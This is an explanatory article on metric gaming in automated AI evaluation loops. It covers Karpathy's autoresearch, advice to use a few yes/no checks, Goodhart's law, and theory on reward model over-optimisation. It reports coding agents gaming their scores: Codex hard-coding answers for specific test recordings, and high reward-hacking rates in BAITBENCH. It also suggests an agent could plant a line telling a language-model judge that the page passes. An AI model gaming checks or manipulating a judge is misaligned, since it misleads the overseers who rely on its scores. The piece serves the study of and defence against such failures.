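# Metric gaming in automated evaluation loops: how many criteria to use, and whether to make them yes/no checks

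## What is an automated evaluation loop, and where does the advice to use a few yes/no checks come from?

In an automated evaluation loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes a change, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the score determines what happens next. The change may be to a program, a set of written instructions, or an AI model itself. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and elsewhere have used such loops for years to tune machine-learning models. This work is called AutoML, and most of it generates changes through random or evolutionary variation. In newer loops, a language model proposes the changes, often for hundreds of rounds without human supervision. People who build these loops tend to pass on the advice to score results with three to six yes/no questions. They say longer lists and 1-to-10 ratings encourage the system to raise its score instead of doing the task well.

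The advice developed around one project, autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released on 7 March 2026. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla.

### One loop, step by step

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to find better ways of training a small language model. It divides the work among three files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent is told not to edit it. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, the optimiser and the batch size. `program.md` is a page of plain-English instructions written by the human.

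In each round, the agent looks at the current state of the code, edits `train.py` to try an idea, and runs it. Training always stops after five minutes of clock time, so a bigger or slower model gets no extra time to learn. The evaluator then prints a single score. Under the *keep-or-revert rule*, if the score has improved, the agent commits the edit to the version history and the next round starts from there; otherwise, it resets the file to its earlier state. The agent completes about twelve rounds an hour, or about a hundred in a night, and Karpathy instructs it never to stop and ask a human.

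The number is validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs, per byte of text, to encode writing from outside its training data. Lower is better. *Parameter Golf*, a write-up of a model-training contest that used the same measure, defines it in a way that comes to this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, $B$ is the text's size in bytes, and $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual $i$-th token, given the tokens before it. A token adds one bit to the total if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if the model gave it 0.01. A model that always gave equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score exactly 8 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes scores comparable between models that split text into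 longer or shorter pieces.

*karpathy/autoresearch*, a walk-through of the code, points out that nothing in this design except the instructions stops the agent from deleting the time limit or rewriting the evaluator. The instructions seem to have been enough here, with Claude (Anthropic's model) as the agent, but agents on other tasks have been less compliant.

Garry's List describes an early progress chart in which the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. Karpathy then ran a longer search of about two days on nanochat, his own small-model training code. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells his results post, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Most fixed things a careful colleague would catch in review, such as a missing multiplier in the attention mechanism, a component with no regularisation, and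 untidy optimiser settings. Karpathy did not call any of it novel research, but he had already tuned this code by hand, and the improvements added up. They also carried over to a model twice as deep, cutting the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

The agent optimised the loss of a small model, but the 11% figure comes from a different measurement on a different model. It is therefore decent evidence that the agent found better training code rather than merely adapting to its own test.

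In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an article for *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, also let the loop run overnight on a company model and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Kahn quotes Karpathy's much broader claim that an agent swarm could do the same for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

### From training code to written instructions

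The claim is easiest to believe when a numeric measure is readily available. Lütke also ran a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, Shopify's template language, with a test suite and a speed benchmark as the evaluator. The programmer Simon Willison counted 93 commits from around 120 automated experiments, and one change alone cut parsing time by about 12%.

A great deal of what people want from language models is prose, and much of it now comes from *skills*, which Anthropic introduced. Willison describes skills as Markdown files (plain text with light formatting) that teach a language model new tricks. For example, a skill might be a few pages of instructions that the model reads before writing a newsletter. An agent can edit those instructions as easily as it edits code, but prose has no benchmark like bits per byte for scoring the results.

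Ole Lehmann proposed an answer in a post on X in March 2026: break "good" into questions with yes or no for an answer. His example was a skill that writes the text of landing pages, the web pages on which a visitor arrives from an advertisement or a link and where the seller hopes for a sign-up or a sale. gu-log's *How to Make Your Claude Skills 10x Better* (2026) retells the post and gives his five questions, which are in substance these:

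- Is there a specific number or result in the headline?
- Is the text free of buzzwords such as "revolutionary" and "synergy"?
- Does the call to action, the line that asks the visitor to do something, use a concrete verb and not "Learn More"?
- Does the opening line speak to a specific pain point?
- Is the whole thing under 150 words?

The questions replace a single rating, in which a judge would read the page and give it a mark from 1 to 10. The reason gu-log offers is that the same person might give the same page an 8 in a good mood and a 6 when tired, whereas the headline either contains a number or doesn't. (This works better for the headline than for the pain point, about which two readers could easily disagree. Putting a question in yes/no form does not settle what counts as a yes.)

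Lehmann's skill initially passed 56% of its checks. In each round, the agent looked at which checks failed most often, made one small edit to the instructions, ran the skill again and compared the scores. It kept or reverted the edit under the same rule as Karpathy's. After four rounds, with three edits kept and one reverted, the pass rate was 92%. Lehmann wrote that this happened "with zero manual work at all", in a passage that bot-vault (2026) clipped from the post.

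### The terms, on the landing-page example

The *goal* is what the designer wants, here a page that persuades visitors to sign up or buy. A loop running overnight cannot observe that, so it optimises a *proxy*, a score that stands in for the goal. Lehmann's proxy is the share of checks that pass. Each question is a *criterion*, one stated requirement for the output, and the five together form a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging one kind of output. (Rubrics often give their criteria different weights.)

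A *yes/no check*, or binary check, is a criterion with only two possible verdicts. A few lines of code can check the criterion about 150 words. The criterion about the pain point needs a reader, which in an unattended loop is a second language model, or a second call to the same one, called the *judge*. A judge can also give a *rating*, a verdict on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A *measured number* differs from both because it comes from a fixed procedure. Examples are bits per byte, loading time and, once the page is live, the percentage of visitors who sign up.

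*Metric gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. For example, a page could pass all five checks but might sell nothing if it opened with an invented statistic, named a problem that no customer has, avoided every listed buzzword, stopped at 140 words and ended with "Claim your spot".

The pass rate can't show whether anything like this happened in Lehmann's own run, and gu-log reports no sign-up or sales figures beside it, but the edits suggest that it may have. One of the kept changes was a rule that the headline must include a specific number or result, which is the first check nearly word for word. Another was a list of banned buzzwords, which matches the second check, and the third was a complete worked example. The agent had largely copied the checks into the writing instructions. If the five checks describe good landing pages well, this was sensible and the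 pages probably got better, but the score would have risen just the same if the checks describe them badly. The checks did place some useful limits on each other. The agent tried a tighter word limit but reverted it when the text became thin, the call to action weakened and the score dropped.

### Where "three to six" comes from

Lehmann also published his version of the loop as an installable skill under the account name olelehmann100kMRR, keeping Karpathy's title, *autoresearch*. In it, he calls three to six checks "the sweet spot" and warns that with more of them the skill "starts parroting eval criteria back instead of actually improving". He rules out scales altogether because they "compound variability". On the blog gu-log, the AI narrator warns about long lists in an aside, describing the problem as "gaming the test", where output passes every item but reads as if it were stitched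 together to satisfy a rubric.

Lehmann's skill file adds one point for each check passed in each run, so four checks on five runs give a maximum of 20 points, and a single changed verdict moves the score by five percentage points. Any rise counts as an improvement, and a change that only ties is reverted. Lehmann also cautions against checks that are too narrow, such as a 200-word limit, which would push the skill towards brevity at the expense of everything else. That advice seems inconsistent with a landing-page list that includes a 150-word limit.

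The yes/no half of the advice is probably older than Lehmann's post. Nick Saraev, who makes videos about business automation, recommends simple binary checks in a video on the same method, which Video Highlight's *Stop Fixing Your Claude Skills. Autoresearch Does It For You* summarises. Saraev's demonstration is a skill for drawing diagrams, with ten diagrams a round, four checks, and a score that goes from 32 out of 40 to 39. The worked example in Lehmann's file has the same skill, the same four checks and the same two scores. Saraev also tells as his own a story that Lehmann credits to "someone", about a loop that cut a loading time from 1100 milliseconds to 67. (The summary puts the gain at 81.3%. A fall from 1100 to 67 would be 94%, so these figures want some caution.)

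From there the rule spread quickly. The newsletter God of Prompt reprinted it almost unchanged. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, wrote that three to five well-chosen binary checks outperform a dozen vague ones. That may well be true, but the two lists differ in both length and quality, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

In *How I Built a Skill That Makes All My Other Skills Better*, Wyndo (2026) describes a rubric for newsletter skills with six to ten dimensions, each rated from 1 to 5. The ratings helped a human see where the weak spots were, but Wyndo did not trust an unattended agent to make judgement calls such as whether an opening line deserves a 3 or a 4. Wyndo therefore turned the weakest dimensions into yes/no checks for the unattended rounds, then returned to the ratings to compare before and after.

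Some people who adapted the loop disagreed. *Autoresearch for Skills*, a descendant of Lehmann's file, keeps the three to six checks but adds as many as five comparisons, in which a judge decides whether the new version beats the old one on some quality. Its stated reason is that "binary alone plateaus quickly". For landing pages, *autoresearch* (ericosiu, 2026) has five simulated experts score each variant until one reaches 85, before testing the winner on real visitors. *Autoresearch Loop Skill* (autosolutionsai-didac) advises against running the loop at all on a goal as subjective as better writing style. Lotte (2026) tried the method on a skill belonging to the software company Langfuse and took from it "a lesson in why the target function matters more than the optimizer".

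The advice came from practitioners' experience, not from an experiment. Lehmann's file cites no trial that ran the same loop with four checks and with twelve, or with yes/no checks and with ratings, and then had an independent reader compare the output. Even without such a trial, the advice is at least plausible.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training models. The model produces many outputs, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score therefore changes the model itself, whereas in Karpathy's loop it only determines which edits to a file are kept. Metric gaming in reinforcement learning is called *reward hacking*.

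The advice makes three claims. The first is that a fixed score gets gamed when a system optimises it hard enough. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The second is that a short list of criteria is harder to game than a long one, and the third is that yes/no checks make a better target than ratings. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false, in which case cutting a rubric from twelve questions to five would give no protection against gaming and would leave seven things unchecked.

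## Why does a score come apart from its goal once it is optimised?

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply rises and falls with inflation, start setting policy by it, and find that the two no longer move together. The better-known wording, about measures that become targets, comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article about audits of British universities.

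Both wordings describe a pattern without giving its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters for evaluation loops because the regressional mechanism, which is noise in the score, may only make the results look too good, while the other three can make the output worse.

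### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. The judge in the landing-page loop will sometimes pass a page that should fail, so the page with the highest score is probably good, but the judge probably also erred in its favour. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, since any inexact measure has some error.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range, but optimisation goes beyond that range. Suppose shorter landing pages sell better among those written so far, most of which run to a few hundred words. A loop that rewarded brevity with no lower limit would soon produce a nine-word page with no price. The existing data can't show whether such a page would sell. Sometimes the model was always too simple, like a straight line drawn through part of a curve. In other cases the relationship changes,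 as when a wind gauge starts to read low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlation that does not run from the proxy to the goal. Companies that can write "cuts payroll time by 40%" in a headline may well sell more than companies that can't, but largely because they have a product that cuts payroll time. The product produces both the number and the sales. An agent that adds the rule "always put a number in the headline", as the agent in Lehmann's run did, changes the headline and leaves the product as it was. (The number might still help a little, if visitors like specific headlines. The mistake is to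 expect the whole of the difference seen between companies.)

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. In an evaluation loop, the agent is like the breeders because the designer has given it the task of raising the pass rate. If the agent has information that a language model will judge the page, it could add a line telling the judge that the page meets all five criteria.

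Choosing the best-scoring page from those people had already written would be pure selection, which produces only the regressional and extremal kinds of failure. An agent that reads the checks and writes new pages to satisfy them is intervening, which can also produce the causal and adversarial kinds.

### The best of a hundred

In the regressional case, let a page's score $U$ be its quality $V$ plus the judge's error $X$. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 pages averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$.

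To find how much of that is quality, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for this kind of proxy. With both means at zero it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The variances are equal here, so half of the winning score is quality and half is luck. The winner's quality is about 1.77, whereas a judge that made no errors would have picked a page of quality 2.51.

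The loop still helps, since a page picked at random has an average quality of 0. More searching helps too, because under these assumptions the expected quality always rises with the score. The problem is that the designer overestimates the quality by a factor of two, and a less accurate judge makes the overestimate larger. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of 100 pages scores 5.61 but has a quality of only 1.12. Someone who chose the judge with the higher final score would therefore choose the worse one.

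Noise can do more harm under a keep-or-revert rule, where the agent's proposals may be worse on average than the version they replace. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which every proposed edit does the same small amount of harm and the loop tests each round's proposals on fresh cases. The loop keeps an edit whenever the noise in its favour exceeds the harm. True performance then falls each round by the size of the harm times the probability of keeping an edit, while every kept edit shows up in the log as a gain. If each edit costs 0.1 points and the loop keeps 30% of them, a hundred rounds cost three points and produce a record of thirty improvements. Trying more candidates per round makes this more likely, and using more test cases makes it less likely. (Most real loops reuse the same test cases, which brings in overfitting as well.)

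### When a few errors are enormous

The result depends heavily on very large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that one page in a thousand makes the judge malfunction and award a huge score, of unpredictable size, that is unrelated to quality. Whenever the candidates include any such pages, one of those pages wins, and its average quality is 0. The last column of this table shows this case, and the other columns repeat the normal case.

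| Candidates tried | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality with rare malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The two judges produce almost the same results up to about a hundred candidates. Beyond that, the page keeps improving in the search that uses one judge, while its quality falls back to its starting level in the search that uses the other.

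The malfunctions are a crude stand-in for what statisticians call a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as $x$ grows, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Personal wealth and stock-market returns are common examples; the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version of the contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model the score as quality plus an independent error, and study the outputs that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of these outputs falls back to the average for all outputs. This happens because an extremely high score is then much more likely to come from one freak error than from excellent quality or a combination of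 the two. If the error has a sufficiently light tail, and quality has no upper bound, average quality grows without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

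In reinforcement learning, developers often try to contain such failures by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces output $x$ and $P(x)$ is the probability that the trained model does. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the original rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

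Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Consider a model that behaves as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produces something that scores above 1,000. Its average score rises by at least about one point. If the original model's chance of scoring above $t$ was $e^{-t}$, a light tail, this change adds about 1 nat of KL divergence. If the chance was $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, it adds about 0.013 nats, and this amount falls towards zero as the high-scoring outputs get rarer and more extreme. A model's average score could therefore rise without limit, with no gain in quality and almost no penalty.

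Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are language models trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 written by a chat model, and also searched for sequences with extremely high scores. The results looked mostly light-tailed, but one plot was ambiguous, and they point out that nobody can search all possible sequences.

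Light-tailed errors give full protection only if they are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. They describe an unbiased judge, whose errors average zero at every level of quality. It makes no errors on very good or very bad outputs, but its errors on middling ones have a variance of 4. If we select hard enough on this judge's scores, the winners are middling outputs that it overrated by chance, and an average accuracy figure would not reveal the problem.

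*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a similar effect on problems with right and wrong answers, where a system generates $N$ answers and submits the one with the highest score. Right and wrong answers have different score distributions, and with enough samples only the upper tails matter. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Most answers that score above 1 are right, but among those that score above 4, wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 17 to 1.

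### Can any proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however the search proceeds. They work in the setting of reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, for what to do in each situation. A version of the landing-page skill is roughly a policy, since it produces one page today and a different one tomorrow. Let $J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average values that policy $\pi$ achieves on the goal and on the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

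$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi') < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no step that raises the score can ever lower the goal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, in which case it hardly counts as a proxy.

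A small example shows why this is so demanding. Suppose pages A, B and C have true values of 0, 2 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3. The proxy ranks the pages correctly, so a loop that chose among these three pages would be safe. But a skill that produces A half the time and C half the time has a true value of 1.5 on average, worse than always producing B, and an average score of 1.5, better than B's score of 1. Once such mixtures are possible, the proxy has to get the spacing between the pages right as well as their order.

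One might hope to escape by considering only sensible policies. Skalse and colleagues tried the policies that come close to the best possible value, and also those that almost always take the same action in the same situation. Neither restriction helps, because each set still contains a continuous range of mixtures. What does help is restricting the choice to a finite list. For any goal and any finite list of policies, some proxy exists that is unhackable, gives different values to at least some policies and does not merely copy the goal's ranking. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof and added a mild condition. The policies must differ from each other in more than one direction, so that they do not all lie on a single line between two extremes.)

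In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy counts clean rooms. This proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one alone. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the third. Leaving a room out of the count also makes the proxy hackable in some cases.

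Lehmann's pass rate is a count of this kind. A keep-or-revert loop also examines a finite list, perhaps a few hundred versions of a skill. The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists for a given list, but not that the designer's proxy is unhackable, and the designer has to write it before knowing which versions the agent will propose. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's behaviour continuously and is closer to the case in which every useful proxy can be hacked.

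The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever find that pair, so a hackable proxy may still be usable in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test for proxies that correlate with the goal under some base policy. Under this test, reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the system worse off on the goal than the base policy was. For a loop, the base policy would be the skill before the first edit. This test is closer to what most designers care about, but it would not count a loop as reward hacking if it gained a lot on the goal and then lost most of that gain.

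### Rise, peak and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how this happens with language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality during optimisation would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the *gold* reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one this model scored higher, then used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score at every point.

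They optimised the proxy score using best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. It resembles one round of an evaluation loop with $n$ candidates. For both methods, they tracked how far the behaviour had moved from the original model using $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 nats for 100 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

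The gold score $R$, measured from a starting value of 0, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods and between proxies. At first, the $\alpha$ term dominates and the gold score rises with the proxy score. Once the $\beta$ term grows faster than the $\alpha$ term, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. By the formulas, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance.

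Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. They found both formulas by trying different shapes, so the fit alone doesn't explain why the scores follow them. Their explanation uses Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Regressional Goodhart accounts for the gold score rising more slowly than the proxy score from the beginning, as in the best-of-100 example. It can't account for the fall, since normal noise never makes quality go down as the score goes up. They attribute the fall, and so most of the $\beta$ term, to extremal Goodhart, as the answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

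Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also gave better gold scores. The larger of the two models optimised (1.2 and 6 billion parameters) did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. A KL penalty did little beyond stopping the process earlier. The paper explains that adversarial Goodhart was not expected because the models were too weak for it, and cautions against extrapolating the curves to models that are strong enough. Current agents are far more capable than the GPT-3 models in these experiments, so that caution now applies.

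This fall seems inconsistent with the light-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues found, because such errors should never cause a fall if they are independent of the output's quality. They suggest that the errors are not independent, and that outputs with unusually large errors in their favour may also tend to be bad, for example because they are far too long.

Researchers have since found similar curves in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on rubric scores. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

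Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that comes from the data behind the proxy. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the optimiser may use and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. Data is an expensive way to raise the ceiling. Taken at face value, the formula would require going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion to double the gain.

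### What this predicts for a loop

A loop's final score should overstate the improvement, and the overstatement should grow with the judge's noise and the number of candidates the agent has tried. Rescoring the winner with a second measure, whose errors are independent of the first's, would remove the part of the overstatement due to luck. This takes little extra work and doesn't require knowing which mechanism is at work.

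Whether the output itself gets worse is harder to predict. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the beginning. The score rises in all four cases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the outcome depends mainly on how accurate the proxy is on the best outputs, and much less on its average accuracy over all outputs. A designer should therefore test a judge on pages near the top of the quality range, which an early trial is least likely to include.

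Stopping early should help if quality follows the rise-and-fall curve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds, in its model, that an agent maximising a proxy with limited information about the goal does worse than an uninformed agent if it is sufficiently capable, but can improve on present performance if it is sufficiently constrained. It is hard to work out from this how many rounds to run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, so KL distances aren't comparable even between those two methods. An agent that rewrites a file of instructions is a third method, and the constants measured for the other two may not apply to it.

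These results don't show how many criteria to use or what form they should take. The theory treats the score as a single quantity, quality plus error, whether it comes from five questions or fifty. Manheim and Garrabrant add only, in a footnote, that several measures together follow similar dynamics. An extra criterion might reduce the error by covering something the others missed, or it might add a new error for the agent to exploit. Kwa and colleagues note that a score with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail, but pass rates and ratings from 1 to 10 both have upper limits, so this doesn't favour either.

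## What do agents do when left alone with a fixed score?

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran Karpathy's loop on a real product and then read the programs it produced. The product helps people memorise the Quran. A user recites to a chat bot, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a program must identify which verses the text contains and where each one begins. The software mishears words, and people repeat themselves or start again. Some recordings aren't recitation at all, and the program should reject those.

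The team had 258 labelled recordings, four of which were not recitation. The score adds up three error rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{detection error} + \text{split error} + \text{rejection error}$$

Detection error measures how far the program's set of verses differs from the labelled set. Split error is the share of words that the program puts in the wrong verse. Rejection error is the share of non-recitation recordings that it fails to reject. Lower is better. The starting program rejected everything and scored 2.

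Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), made three runs each. Both worked under the keep-or-revert rule, with the same instructions to try one idea at a time and to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. Each run lasted at most 30 experiments or one hour. Neither agent could edit the scoring program, but after each experiment the program listed the recordings that had gone wrong and their correct verse numbers.

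Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude 0.0783, and even the worst Codex run beat the best Claude run. Yet all six programs used the same basic method. They even out spelling differences, use short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then align the transcript with that chapter's text. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. The Claude runs stopped at about that point. Claude described the remaining errors as unwinnable and refused to write special cases for single recordings. Codex kept going and wrote them, including an entry in one program that maps a single garbled transcript straight to the right verse.

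Verse numbers in this data have six digits, so the team could count them in the finished code. The three Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and the Claude programs contained none. The count is rough because it includes any legitimate constants, such as the number of a chapter's first verse, and misses special cases that depend on words instead of numbers. Codex wrote at least one special case of that kind.

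The labelled answers themselves scored about 0.008, because two of the labels were inconsistent. Two Codex runs scored 0.0061 and 0.0050, better than the labelled answers, but below 0.008 a lower score no longer meant a better program. Codex broke no rule, since the instructions did not forbid memorising.

### The same task with a hidden test

For a second study, the team let the agents optimise on 151 of the recordings and kept the other 107 as a held-out test, whose cases and results the agents never see. The team wrote down beforehand that they expected Codex's score to drop much more than Claude's between the visible and the hidden recordings, and Codex's lead to shrink or reverse.

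| | Claude Code, three runs | Codex, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: score on visible recordings | 0.088, 0.085, 0.062 | 0.006, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Study 1: verse numbers in the code | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
| Study 2: score on visible recordings | 0.044, 0.098, 0.066 | 0.008, 0.045, 0.008 |
| Study 2: score on hidden recordings | 0.080, 0.153, 0.131 | 0.087, 0.588, 0.079 |
| Study 2: hidden score without rejection error | 0.080, 0.153, 0.131 | 0.087, 0.088, 0.079 |

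The memorising stopped completely. Codex's three programs contained no verse numbers, and its general method worked better on new recordings than Claude's did, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121 once rejection is set aside. This surprised the team, who had concluded from the first study that Codex's solution would not transfer. Two Codex runs still pushed the visible score down to 0.008, about a tenth of their hidden score, but the extra tuning did no harm. It was just wasted. (The agents' best runs were practically level, at 0.0793 and 0.0796, so Codex's advantage was mainly in consistency.)

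Askarbekuly and colleagues count their first prediction as confirmed because the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 4.5 times as large for Codex as for Claude. Nearly all of that difference comes from one recording. The hidden set had only two recordings that weren't recitation, so missing one adds 0.5 to the rejection error, and one Codex run missed one. Without the rejection error, the average gaps are nearly the same, at 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude.

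The same recordings inflate the paper's comparison with the hand-built program the company had been using. That program scored 0.760 on the hidden recordings and the best agent-written one scored 0.079, about a tenfold improvement, but a single missed rejection again accounts for 0.5 of the 0.760. Without it, the improvement is about threefold. That is still a very good result for an hour of unattended work, and the application now uses the agent's program.

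### Why the memorising stopped

The team changed four things between the studies. They added the hidden test, removed the correct verse numbers from the failure reports, told both agents that a hidden test existed and that memorised answers would not carry over, and separated the runs more strictly. The agents never saw the hidden test's results, so the test can't have changed their behaviour by itself. The memorising probably stopped because the agents were told about the test and its consequences for memorised answers, because the answers were no longer there to copy, or both.

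The distinction matters because, if the notice alone was enough, a designer could add a sentence to the instructions and keep showing the agent the answers. The paper says that settling this would require an experiment that varies only the notice, yet its conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure".

Three runs per agent is also very few. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so if the agents were identical, Codex would still take the top three places one time in 20. No result from this design could have been stronger than that. The first study is convincing because anyone can look up the memorised answers in the code, but it covers only one task and one version of each agent.

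A larger experiment suggests that the contrast between the two agents isn't a lasting trait of either company's models. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a loop copied from autoresearch and planted an optional shortcut in the data. In one task, each row of a table belonged to an entity, such as a customer, and each entity's results were shifted by a fixed amount. A program could look up a customer's earlier results and skip most of the learning. This worked on the public test, which had the same customers, but failed on a hidden test with new ones. Language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs across all tasks as reward hacking, a term that papers on agents generally use for any metric gaming. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.0% for GPT-5.4.

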